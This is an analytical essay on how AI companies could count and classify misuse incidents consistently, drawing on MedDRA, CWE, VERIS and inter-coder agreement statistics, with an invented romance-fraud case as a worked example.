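Accounts are the easiest of these to count reliably, and Anthropic counted them in its study of cyber misuse. But if one group held 100 of the 832 banned accounts, its habits would count 100 times as much in the percentages as those of someone with one account. An account may also belong to a victim. Anthropic found that criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion collective had stolen a company's API key, a code that gives software access to an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

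Counting actors solves this but hides how much each one did. GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for the Russian espionage group that rebuilt its malware. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets. The group stole drone technology, took over WhatsApp accounts, and copied more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Counting by actor would treat all of this, and anything the group did later, as one case.

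The public cares most about victims, but the number of victims depends on which affected parties are counted. Another ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 client organisations, which had customers of their own.

The operation is probably the best main unit, because it matches what investigators try to stop and doesn't change when the fraudsters open another ten accounts. Its record can include the numbers of accounts, victims and companies involved. Without them, a count of operations would give a lone amateur the same weight as the dating-app studio with thousands of targets.

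The main objection is the work required, since a company that bans accounts automatically cannot investigate each one to see who else is involved. It could still report all its banned accounts, report the operations it found among those it investigated, and state what share of the accounts it has linked to an operation.

### Deciding whether two operations are the same

Misuse needs its own version of "independently fixable", and the nearest is whether one intervention would stop both activities. If the police arrested the dating fraudsters, all 60 accounts would stop operating, so they count as one incident. But the test fails when criminals share a supplier, because closing a shop that sells ready-made fake profiles might stop twenty gangs that have never heard of one another.

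A better test is common control, meaning whether the same people direct both activities, but it fails when one operator works for many clients. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran more than a hundred social media bots for its customers. Two customers could be promoting quite different causes, and it would be odd to count their campaigns as one influence operation.

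A common goal is not enough either, since nearly all fraudsters want money. Shared tools are even weaker evidence, because anyone can download tools such as PentAGI, a framework for automating attacks with AI agents. Anthropic also says that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

A workable rule would require both common control and a common plan. The invented fraud would be one operation, because one group directs the accounts, and the letters and portraits serve the same deception. This reasoning resembles CVE's rule about conditions that depend on each other. The influence business would have one record for each client's campaign, and GTG-20006 would have several records. The Cambodian group would have one record if the same people moved targets between its four schemes, and more if separate teams ran them.

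Investigators can often tell that the same people run two sets of accounts long before they can identify them, so activity can be grouped by who controls it without naming anyone. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) recommends a unit that French and EU officials use against foreign propaganda, the "information manipulation set". It groups behaviour, tools and resources that may belong to the same actor, even if nobody knows who that is.

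Sometimes companies cannot tell whether accounts belong to the same operation. In its "Tech and Tariffs" case, OpenAI found that an account had posted images previously shared by accounts from another Chinese-origin operation, but did not consider this enough to establish a connection. The ShinyHunters affiliates are a harder example. They had their own tools and ways of working. Anthropic judged them part of the same operation based on their approaches and objectives, but another company might reasonably have counted several operations.

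When it is unclear whether two records describe the same operation, keeping them separate with a "may be the same as" note is better than merging them. Two records are easy to merge later because everything in both goes into one, but splitting a record means working out which accounts, victims and payments belong to which operation. The notes also let analysts publish a range. If 100 records include ten separate pairs that may match, there were between 90 and 100 operations.

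The rule also has to cover groups that come back after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports the return of an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. If the same people resume the same plan, their activity should stay under the old record, with new dates. Otherwise every ban and return would add an incident, and a company that banned people quickly would appear to have more misuse than one that was slow to notice.

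### Matching reports from different companies

Duplicates are common even in public sources. *The Agent Incident Registry* started with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. Counting the duplicates would have inflated the total by almost a quarter. The registry used shared identifiers, sources and quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles to find possible duplicates, and a person reviewed every proposed match.

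Private company records are harder to match because they may have nothing visibly in common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that people may use different AI models at different points in their work. Company A has letters and company B has portraits, so comparing the contents of their files would not reveal the connection. The companies would need to compare details such as payment methods, phone numbers and internet addresses, or hear from a dating site that had seen both the letters and the portraits. Sharing such details intrudes on users' privacy, which is especially concerning if some of the banned users turn out to be innocent.

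Passing on an identifier from the start is easier than matching cases afterwards. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian group after a lead from WhatsApp. If WhatsApp had already opened a record, it could have sent the identifier with the lead. CVE has a similar precaution, under which organisations that assign identifiers should ask whether the person requesting one has already asked elsewhere.

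In the invented fraud, suppose company A opens M-0417 for its 40 accounts and company B, unaware of this, opens M-0431 for its 20. A dating site then sends both companies the same fake profile. The companies agree that the cases match and keep M-0417, which is older and more widely cited. M-0431 remains as a pointer to M-0417, which now lists 60 accounts and two companies. If the companies later discover that five of B's accounts belonged to another gang, they move those five to a new record, M-0502, and leave the other 55 in M-0417.

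### Refused requests, blocked attempts and unknown harm

The definition of misuse includes attempts but doesn't say how far an attempt must go to be recorded. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts a near miss only if something independent of the AI system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't count.

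By that reasoning, a scam that failed because a chatbot refused to help would not count. Excluding it makes sense for a database of harm, but a record of misuse would then lose attempts whenever company A improved its safeguards, even if fraudsters were trying as hard as ever.

Putting everything into one total is no better. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) built an index from harms that happened, misuse that companies thwarted, and allegations in lawsuits. The paper acknowledges that this index is a very noisy signal of how often AI goes wrong or nearly does.

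*The Agent Incident Registry* handles this better by recording actual harm in a separate field. Of its 487 records, 184 involved harm to a real party. Responsible disclosure, in which someone reports a weakness so that others can fix it, produced 199 of the records, and only two of those involved harm. Requiring harm for inclusion would have excluded the other 303 records. Without the separate field, the disclosures would have looked like attacks.

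A misuse scheme could do the same with a status field.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Refused | The AI system declined, and the attempt went no further |
| Interrupted | The attempt got further, but someone or something stopped it before any harm |
| Carried out, harm unknown | The person did what they intended with the AI, and nobody knows the result |
| Harm confirmed | Evidence shows that someone suffered harm |

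Company A would first enter the hypothetical fraud as "carried out, harm unknown". When a bank reports a loss, the status changes to "harm confirmed" but the identifier stays the same. If some victims paid and a bank stopped others from paying, the record should show the most serious outcome.

Each company's part needs its own status too. Suppose A's chatbot had refused and the group had written its letters with an open-weight model. A's entry would be "refused", but the operation would still be "harm confirmed". A single status for the whole case would omit either A's refusal or the victims' losses.

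Refusals still need a threshold. A single refused request for a scam letter might come from a novelist, a researcher or a curious teenager, and the number of refusals depends heavily on how strict the company's filters are. A company could publish a separate total for single refusals and open a record only when there is other evidence of intent, such as several accounts rewording the same request until one gets through. "Harm unknown" would probably be the most common status in company records, since AI companies rarely hear from victims. A regulator that needs only cases of confirmed harm could filter those records out, and a bank that later traced a loss to one of them could update that record.

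## How finely to divide the categories

Once companies agree on what counts as one incident, they have to decide on the scheme's granularity, or how narrow its categories should be. A category like "fraud" covers many cases but gives a bank little idea of what to look for. "Romance fraud with AI-made portraits" is more useful to the bank but might include only three cases a year.

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a taxonomy for attacks on AI systems. They wanted reports to be easy to fill in but detailed enough for engineers, researchers and regulators to act on. Drug-safety specialists face a related conflict. According to *A case report* (2008), an article on grouping drug reactions, precise coding requires many terms, but poorly connected terms leave analysts with sparse data, so they can miss a dangerous drug. MedDRA and CWE both arrange their categories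 in levels, so people can record a case under a specific category and count it under a broader one.

### MedDRA's five levels

*Hepatobiliary adverse drug reactions during treatment with olaparib* (2026), a study of a cancer drug, traces the term "acute cholestatic hepatitis" (liver inflammation in which bile does not flow properly) through all five levels of MedDRA.

| Level, from narrowest to broadest | Example | Terms at this level, September 2025 |
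|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Acute cholestatic hepatitis | 90,471 |
| Preferred term | Hepatitis cholestatic | 27,163 |
| High level term | Cholestasis and jaundice | 1,739 |
| High level group term | Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders | 337 |
| System organ class | Hepatobiliary disorders | 27 |

A coder chooses only the lowest level term. The four levels above it follow automatically, because MedDRA's maintainers have already fixed the links.

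The bottom level contains the different ways people describe the same thing, including synonyms, abbreviations and small details. Each entry belongs to a preferred term, which stands for a single medical concept. For example, "Bruising of face" and "Bruising of leg" both belong to "Contusion". Analysts usually count by preferred term.

Sometimes the maintainers decide not to separate two terms. Some people use "cardiac insufficiency" for a milder condition than "cardiac failure", while others treat the two as synonyms. According to ICH, the maintainers knew that many users would disagree, but made the terms synonyms because this was the most practical way to keep the data consistent. A misuse scheme could likewise make "scam" and "fraud" synonyms.

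### One primary place for counting

A preferred term can belong to several of the 27 system organ classes, because some classes describe a part of the body, others a cause such as infection, and others a purpose such as surgery. To avoid double counting, each term has one primary class, and a table covering all the classes counts the term only there. Someone searching a single class will also find terms whose primary class is a different one.

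ICH chooses the primary class by rule. A disease normally goes under the part of the body where it mainly appears. Birth defects, tumours and infections are exceptions and go in their own classes, so that analysts see each kind together in routine tables. If a term fits more than one exception, birth defects come before tumours, and tumours before infections. "Congenital teratoma", a tumour present at birth, therefore counts as a birth defect and has a secondary place among the tumours.

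Companies could use a similar rule for malware built to spy on dissidents. If they made hacking its primary category and surveillance its secondary one, the case would count once in the overall total, and people studying surveillance could still find it. A table that counted only primary categories would understate surveillance, so it would be better to publish two figures for each category, one for cases where it is primary and one for cases where it is either primary or secondary. The second set of figures would add up to more than the number of incidents, so it would need a note warning readers of this.

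### Queries that gather scattered terms

Even when each term has several places in MedDRA, there may be no single branch that holds everything relevant to a question. *How to interact with medical terminologies* (2020) gives the example of heart attacks. A report might contain the diagnosis "Myocardial infarction" or only a blood test result that suggests one, "Troponin T increased". MedDRA doesn't link test results to the conditions they indicate, so an analyst who searches only the branch for heart disease will miss the second report. The group "Coronary artery disorders" also includes "Chest discomfort", which could have many other causes.

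According to *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* (2019), a preferred term can also have only one high level term within a class, so a single high level term seldom covers a whole safety question. COVID-19 had the same problem because, as O'Hare and colleagues describe, the maintainers placed its new terms in at least four classes, including those for infections, investigations and medical procedures.

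Standardised MedDRA Queries get round this by providing ready-made lists of preferred terms, from any branch, that relate to one condition. *Patterns of use and impact of standardised MedDRA query analyses* (2017) reports that each list usually contains about 50 to 200 terms. Many have a narrow version, for cases that very probably involve the condition, and a broad version that adds terms giving weaker evidence of it.

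Different users need different lists. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built 104 of their own for reviewing new drugs (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025, *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*). The standard query for acute pancreatitis leaves out alcoholic pancreatitis, but the FDA's list includes it, partly because a doctor running a trial may blame a patient's drinking for pancreatitis that the drug caused. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* (2022) proposes a third kind of list, made up of near-synonyms for use on product labels. All three kinds work on the same coded reports, so nobody has to recode them.

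A misuse scheme could have standard queries too. In the invented fraud, a narrow query for romance fraud would find company A's record of the letters. Company B may know only that someone made many fake profile pictures, so its record would appear in a broad query, which would also return fake profiles made for propaganda. Bank investigators might want the broad query, while a government statistician would probably use the narrow one.

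### How the choice of level changes what analysts find

The FDA reviewers built their lists because similar complaints can be coded under different terms. One doctor might write "insomnia" and another "trouble falling asleep" for the same complaint. Coders would then enter "Insomnia" and "Initial insomnia", and a table of preferred terms would make insomnia look less common than it was. "Lethargy", "Listless" and "Fatigue" are in three different system organ classes. The broader levels of the hierarchy don't always help, because a reviewer collecting all the terms for abdominal pain would need at least two high level terms, which also include "Hiccups" and "Breath odour".

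Proestel and colleagues tested the lists on 459 late-stage clinical trials. For drugs already known to cause a reaction, they checked whether it was more common among people who took the drug than in the control group. The reaction was more common with the drug for 93% of the narrow lists and 94% of the broad ones. This was true for 75% of the lists that also used rules about things like laboratory results, but there were only four of these.

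The test shows that the lists mostly work, but it was easy to pass. Even a tiny difference in the right direction counted as success, so a list with no connection to the drug would pass about half the time. The researchers also didn't compare their lists with single preferred terms, so the results cannot show how much the grouping helped.

Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009) compared levels in *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*. They took reports on 26 drugs that the FDA received from 2001 to 2005 and used three statistical methods to search for signals, meaning reactions reported unusually often with a particular drug. They then calculated what share of the signals were useful discoveries, which they defined as reactions missing from the drug's original US label but supported by published evidence. With all three methods, the share was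 lowest for preferred terms, higher for high level terms and highest for standard queries.

This is better evidence for grouping, though it concerns the quality of the signals, not how many real risks each level missed. Grouping also added a step, because an analyst who got a signal from a standard query still had to find out which terms had caused it.

Broad groups can also hide changes. If a new scam goes from 5 cases a year to 10 inside a category that normally has 100, the category rises to 105, a rise that is easy to miss. It is probably best to look for changes at more than one level and keep the narrow codes available, so that analysts can look inside any group that changes.

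### CWE and the problem with broad codes

CWE has four main levels: pillar, class, base and variant. The Heartbleed bug, which let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers, shows how they differ.

| Level | A weakness that covers Heartbleed | Typical detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Improper control of a resource through its lifetime | The most abstract kind of weakness |
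| Class | Improper restriction of operations within the bounds of a memory buffer | Abstract, and usually independent of any language or technology |
| Base | Out-of-bounds read | Specific enough to suggest ways to detect or prevent the flaw |
| Variant | Buffer over-read | Tied to a particular kind of product, language or resource |

MITRE discourages people from assigning real vulnerabilities to any of the ten pillars, or to many of the classes, and generally prefers a base or a variant. A programmer who learns that software has "improper control of a resource" doesn't know what to fix, while "out-of-bounds read" suggests that the program failed to check how much memory it was reading.

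The full list is unwieldy for routine coding, though, so the US National Vulnerability Database uses a selection of about 130 entries. Other organisations can still assign a more specific code when they have studied the flaw closely.

AI companies could adopt MITRE's preference for specific codes, but they should accept broad ones more readily. Someone classifying a software flaw can often examine the source code. Company B cannot examine letters written on company A's system, so a broad code may be the most accurate one it can assign. If the scheme required more detail, company B would have to guess, and readers could not tell its guesses from findings. It would be better to let company B enter a broad code and narrow it later.

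### What detail costs when there are few cases

MedDRA's thousands of terms are workable partly because there are so many reports. The FDA alone receives about two million a year. Counts of AI misuse operations will be far smaller.

Suppose ten companies together record 500 incidents a year and sort them into 25 categories. There are 250 combinations of company and category, which statisticians call cells, and each cell contains two incidents on average.

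If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in a cell follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* incidents when the average is *λ* is *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>*λ*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!. With an average of two, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three incidents are about 13.5%, 27.1%, 27.1% and 18.0%. These add up to 85.7%, so the probability of four or more is about 14.3%.

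About 36 of the 250 cells would therefore have at least twice their average count in a year when nothing had changed, and about 34 would be empty. A real increase would also be easy to miss. If misuse in one cell doubled, raising its average from two to four, the count would reach four only 57% of the time.

Fewer categories make false alarms much rarer.

| Categories | Cells for ten companies | Average per cell | Chance that a cell at least doubles by luck | Expected false alarms a year |
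|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 250 | 2 | 14.3% | 36 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 3.2% | 3 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.2 |

The companies could also keep all 25 categories and pool their counts. Each category would then average 20 incidents, and the chance of 40 or more would be below one in 10,000. This is a strong argument for a shared scheme, because pooling can make categories useful that are too fine for one company's figures.

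In real data, a new tool may lead several groups to try the same trick in the same month, which makes high counts more common than the Poisson formula predicts. Categories also differ in size. If fraud accounted for 300 of the 500 incidents, the other 24 categories would average only about eight incidents each across all ten companies. Analysts also wouldn't know a cell's true average, so they would compare each year's count with earlier counts that were also subject to chance.

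Rare categories can still be useful. A category for biological weapons might contain only one case a year, too few to show a trend, but the people responsible for preventing such attacks would want to read that case.

### A single tree or separate questions

The designers of a tree have to decide which question comes first. If they divide misuse by what the person did and then by harm, "financial loss" will appear under fraud, hacking and harassment, and anyone who wants all the financial losses has to search every branch. If they divide by harm first, hacking will appear under several kinds of harm.

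The order of questions matters most when people can't answer the first one. Slides on the website of EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, describe this problem in an earlier version of MedDRA. Its hierarchy forced a distinction between medication errors and other issues with how people used a product, yet some terms filed under errors didn't specify that anyone had made an error. A misuse tree that began with the attacker's motive would have the same fault, since investigators often see what someone did before they learn why.

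Security specialists have an alternative in VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. Verizon, the US telecoms company, developed it for studying data breaches. VERIS has four main facets:

- The actor is whoever caused the incident, such as an outsider, an employee or a business partner.
- The action is what they did, such as hacking, using malware or deceiving someone.
- The asset is what they affected, such as a server, a laptop or a person.
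- The attribute is what the asset lost, which can be confidentiality, integrity or availability.

In its 2012 breach report, Verizon used three kinds of actor, seven of action, five of asset and three of attribute. Those 18 labels allow 315 combinations. A tree that distinguished the same cases would need 315 branches at its lowest level. Adding a new action would require 45 more branches in the tree but only one more label in a scheme with facets.

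Facets can also fail to show which answers belong together. If a record lists an outsider and an employee as actors, and hacking and error as actions, the reader has to guess who did what. Recording separate answers for each company's part would solve some of this in a misuse scheme. Company A's entry would list text and company B's would list images, so readers would know that company B's system made the portraits.

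The labels in VERIS don't suit AI misuse well. "Misuse" is one of its seven actions, but it means abuse of access by someone who already has it, such as an employee. In the invented fraud, the asset would be a person and the lost attribute would be integrity, because VERIS treats changing someone's behaviour as a loss of integrity. Few banks would think to look for romance fraud under integrity. VERIS also has no main facet for what an AI system contributed.

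A scheme can still arrange the categories within a facet as a tree. VERIS, for example, treats phishing as one variety of deception. This keeps the broad categories few enough for counting incidents, while people who need more detail can use the narrow ones.

### Whether every incident can have exactly one place

Categories are exhaustive if every case fits at least one of them and mutually exclusive if no case fits more than one. Sidhu and colleagues left open whether a taxonomy can be both and still be informative.

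Designers can easily make categories exhaustive by adding "other", but making them mutually exclusive is harder because people combine methods. The Cambodian group, for example, ran four kinds of scam. A single list could give the group one place by having a broad category for scams, which would hide the differences between them, or by having a category for each combination. The second approach would soon produce too many categories, since seven kinds of activity can occur in 127 combinations.

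Even with facets, one operation can still involve two activities or two harms. The scheme can let coders choose several answers to each question and mark one as primary, as MedDRA does with its classes. Each incident then has exactly one primary answer to each question, so the counts of primary answers add up to the number of incidents, and the other answers preserve the detail.

This depends on a clear rule for choosing the primary answer. For activities, the rule could be to choose the one that directly causes the harm. If a group hacks a politician's email and then publishes doctored extracts to sway an election, the influence campaign would be primary and the hacking secondary.

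### A small core with optional detail

The few facets that every company would record could take the form of three questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What did the person do? | Deceive people for gain; run a covert influence campaign; break into computers; track or profile people; make abusive content; work on weapons; attack or copy an AI system |
| What did the AI contribute? | Text or conversation; images, audio or video; code or control of software; research or analysis; nothing, because it was the target |
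| What did the victims lose, or what could they have lost? | Money or property; privacy; life or health; dignity or peace of mind; honest public debate |

Each question would also have the answers "other" and "not known", bringing the total to 23 labels. The status field would stay separate. This is only a sketch, and coders would need to try it on real cases to see whether they chose the same answers.

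The three questions separate cases that a single heading would merge. Criminals who steal files for ransom and spies who read a dissident's email both break into computers, but the criminals' victims lose money, while the dissident loses privacy.

Below the core, companies could add whatever detail they have. Banks might want the type of scam, network defenders might want MITRE's attack techniques, and biosecurity specialists would want biological weapons separated from conventional ones. Each detailed code should belong to just one core answer, so that software can fill in the core answer automatically, as it does with MedDRA's upper levels.

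The invented fraud might look like this once companies A and B had linked their records and a bank had confirmed a loss:

| Field | Company A's part | Company B's part | Joint record, M-0417 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person did | Deceive people for gain | Not known | Deceive people for gain |
| What the AI contributed | Text or conversation | Images, audio or video | Text or conversation (primary); images, audio or video |
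| What the victims lost or could have lost | Money or property | Not known | Money or property (primary); dignity or peace of mind |
| Status | Carried out, harm unknown | Carried out, harm unknown | Harm confirmed |
| Optional detail | Romance scam | Fake profile pictures | Romance scam; fake profile pictures; translation by an open-weight model |

Company B's two "not known" answers are useful information. They show that the company found something suspicious but couldn't tell what it was for.

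With 500 incidents a year across all companies, the seven activities would average about 71 each. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, or about 8 here. Analysts could therefore be fairly confident that a rise of a quarter or more above that average was real, but a rise of 10% would be hard to distinguish from chance. A single company with a tenth of the incidents would average about seven per activity, so its annual changes would be much less informative.

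If detail is optional, busy companies will leave it out, and the detailed figures will mostly describe the companies with the largest investigation teams. Publishing the number of records that have each kind of detail would at least make this visible. Suppose 120 records involved deception for gain, 60 of them gave the type of scam, and 30 of those were romance scams. The share of romance scams should then be reported as "30 of the 60 with a known type", because dividing by 120 would count the 60 records with no type given as something other than romance scams.

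### What to learn from "other"

MedDRA has separate labels for two situations that people often call "other". "Not otherwise specified" means that the report gave no further detail, as with a headache of unknown type. "Not elsewhere classified" means that the terms are specific but don't fit any existing group. ICH has accepted no new terms of the first kind since version 6.1 and asks coders to use the most specific term available. It uses the second kind only to group terms, so coders cannot enter it for a case. Similarly, when the US National Vulnerability Database cannot give a flaw a CWE code, it uses one label if there is too little information and another if the weakness is outside the set of CWE codes it uses.

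The distinction between "not known" and "other" matters because they need different remedies. If more cases are "not known", companies may need to investigate further or share more information, and new categories won't help. If more cases are "other", people may be misusing AI in ways that the scheme's designers didn't expect.

Suppose "other" usually accounts for 25 of the 500 answers to the first question, and one year it accounts for 60. Chance alone would almost never produce such a jump, so someone should read all 60 cases. If 40 of them describe the same new activity, the scheme should probably add a category for it, although this will complicate comparisons with earlier years. If the 60 have little in common, a new category would be as miscellaneous as "other".

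Coders in a hurry may put a strange case under the nearest familiar heading, so the "other" category can stay small even when the scheme is working badly. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample from the largest categories. A category probably needs dividing if it holds most of the incidents or if its sample contains cases that call for quite different responses.

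## Getting different people to choose the same category

A set of categories is useful for counting only if different coders apply it the same way. Suppose two people at company A read the letters in the invented fraud. One sees 40 accounts writing as imaginary lovers and chooses "deceive people for gain". The other notices that none of the letters asks for money and chooses "not known". If companies settle such cases differently, one may report more fraud than another simply because its coders are quicker to infer a motive.

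### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of incidents on which two coders choose the same category, but some of those matches are luck. If both coders call most incidents fraud, they will often agree even if neither reads the files. Cohen's kappa, usually written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

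Expected agreement is how often the coders would agree if each assigned categories at random, using each category as often as they usually do. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into fraud and other misuse.

| | Second coder: fraud | Second coder: other |
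|---|---|---|
| First coder: fraud | 60 | 10 |
| First coder: other | 10 | 20 |

If two people classify 100 incidents as "fraud" or "other" and agree on 80, their observed agreement is 0.80. If each calls 70% of the incidents fraud, they would both choose "fraud" 49% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7) and both choose "other" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), for an expected agreement of 0.58. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", though these labels are only conventions.

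A kappa from 100 incidents is also imprecise. In this example, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.34 to 0.71. Coding 400 incidents would narrow it to about 0.43 to 0.62.

### When one category dominates

Now suppose each coder calls 95 of the 100 incidents fraud. They agree on 91 frauds and one other case, so observed agreement is 92%. Expected agreement is 90.5%, and kappa is only about 0.16. Neither the 92% nor the kappa alone shows that the coders agreed on nearly every incident but on only one of the nine that at least one of them placed outside fraud.

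The same problem affects tests of automated coding. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six language models rate software vulnerabilities from short descriptions. On one of the questions, how complex an attack would have to be, the best model was right 84.66% of the time, compared with 83.85% for always answering "low".

Some researchers use other statistics when categories are very uneven. *Getting the whole story*, a study of patients' complaints and staff reports about unsafe care, used one called Gwet's AC1. In patients' reports, the study found agreement of 0.69 on the broad area of a problem but only 0.55 on the narrower category.

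High overall agreement can also mask low agreement on one category. In *Can nonclinicians classify medication discrepancies as accurately as clinical pharmacists?*, trained research assistants and a pharmacist classified 945 discrepancies. Their overall agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that also works with more than two coders. Alpha was 0.92 for duplicated medicines but only 0.31 for "other". The researchers reviewed the disputed "other" cases and found that the pharmacist had called all of them "other", while the assistants had called them omissions. Anyone publishing a shared scheme should therefore report agreement for each category, along with a table showing which categories each coder chose.

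### How often trained coders disagree

Little evidence exists on how consistently people use MedDRA. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, searched the medical literature and found only one study in which two people had independently coded the same events. The coders, who were experienced but new to MedDRA, coded 260 descriptions from a clinical trial and chose different preferred terms for 12% of them. Higher in the hierarchy, they differed on about 5%. MedDRA has thousands of terms, so few of their matches can have been luck, and correcting for chance would probably make little difference.

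These results are good and support coding narrowly and counting broadly, but they come from two people and one trial, published in 2005. A medical committee also judged 8% of the codings inaccurate even though the coders had found them easy, so agreement between coders does not show that they are right.

There is more evidence on CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, and it is less encouraging. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and had each score four vulnerabilities. One CVSS question, called Scope, asks whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's security boundary. The study tested Scope on five vulnerabilities, and for each one about 60% of people gave one answer and 40% gave the other.

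Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) were different. Nobody had given the participants new facts, so much of the disagreement between people may come from the same uncertainty that makes one person change their mind.

The study probably overstates how often people disagree about CVSS in general, because the researchers chose questions that experts had described as troublesome. Still, the vulnerabilities were of common types, and most participants found the descriptions clear.

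Organisations can also differ in consistent ways. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared vulnerability severity scores from CNAs (the organisations that assign CVE identifiers) with those from the US National Vulnerability Database, and found that scoring tendencies varied with the type of organisation. A test of agreement within one AI company would miss such differences, because colleagues learn the same habits. To detect them, Companies A and B would need to code some of the same cases.

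### Agreement on AI incidents

Several recent studies have measured how well people agree about AI incidents. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 public incidents involving children and compared how two coders labelled a random 150 of them. In a pilot study reported in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of ten incidents and placed each in a risk tier of the EU's AI Act. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked people to judge incidents against a precisely worded question, such as whether a self-driving car had been involved in injury or property damage. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), five engineers sorted failures of the systems that run AI models into four causes, and the researchers then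 had 31 of the failures labelled again.

| Study | Judgement | Size of comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Cause of a service failure | 31 incidents | κ = 0.89 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | 150 incidents | α = 0.73 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match to a question about chatbots and self-harm | 4 coders | κ = 0.68 on average |
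| Jiao and colleagues | What failed | 150 incidents | α = 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether serious harm was plausible | 150 incidents | κ = 0.58 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match to a question about self-driving cars | 3 coders | κ = 0.56 on average |
| MIT | Risk tier under the EU AI Act | 10 incidents | Weighted κ = 0.56 |
| MIT | Severity of harm | 10 incidents, 10 ratings each | Weighted κ = 0.31 |

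Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements, such as a severity rating of 2 versus 3, less than large ones. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different statistics and different mixes of cases.

The best result, 0.89, came from a scheme with only four categories. The researchers had also tested its rules on about a fifth of the incidents and rewritten the rules before the main coding began. But engineers classifying service failures don't have to judge anyone's intentions, so copying the method may not be enough for misuse coders to reach 0.89.

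Jiao and colleagues report that distinguishing improper from malicious use was among the judgements on which their coders agreed least. This is their most worrying result for misuse, because the definition of a misuse incident depends on a similar judgement about intent. Coders may therefore disagree about whether to count a case at all, before they choose a category. The researchers treat their findings about what failed as provisional, following a convention that requires an alpha above 0.80 for firm conclusions.

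### Written rules and their side effects

The obvious way to get people to choose the same category is to give them better instructions. O'Hare and colleagues report that a working group of ICH, the council that owns MedDRA, updates two "Points to Consider" documents with every MedDRA release, one on choosing terms and the other on retrieving and presenting coded data. A companion document gives detailed examples and answers questions about difficult topics, such as medication errors.

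The rules cover choices that sensible people would make differently. For example, a doctor may report both a diagnosis and its symptoms, and a coder could record all of them or only the diagnosis. Under the guidance, coders should not make a diagnosis themselves if the report gives only symptoms.

Rules that make coding more consistent can also hide what an analyst wants to find. Under the version of the guidance that Schroll and colleagues examined, coders had to record "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration, and could record it as a suicide attempt only if the report clearly stated that purpose. This stops coders from guessing, but the reviewers pointed out that it also makes suicide attempts much harder to detect in drug trials.

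A rule for the invented fraud would involve the same trade-off. If coders could choose "deceive people for gain" only when a letter asked for money, they would agree more often, but they would miss every group that asked for money by phone. A better rule might accept other signs, such as one account using several false identities or telling many targets the same story about an emergency.

Rules are particularly useful at the borders between categories. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) categorises how organisations respond to AI incidents. Under its rules, switching off a feature because of an incident is a corrective action, while routine monitoring is an operational control. A misuse scheme needs similar rules, for example to separate surveillance from hacking.

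People also have to read the rules. About 30% of the participants in the CVSS survey had never read the official documentation. Those who used it while scoring did better, whereas years of experience with CVSS made no difference. The documentation may not explain the better scoring, since careful people may be more likely to look things up. Wunder and colleagues also found that the guidance was spread across three documents, while 77% of participants used an online calculator that showed only brief explanations. They recommend putting fuller guidance in the calculator. A misuse scheme could likewise show each rule beside the question it applies to.

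### Keeping the evidence and the doubt

Even with good rules, coders will disagree on some incidents. Paeth and colleagues report that the designers of CSET's harm taxonomy reduced the variation between coders by repeatedly revising definitions, examples and procedures, but could not eliminate it, partly because coders brought different cultural and personal experiences to the work.

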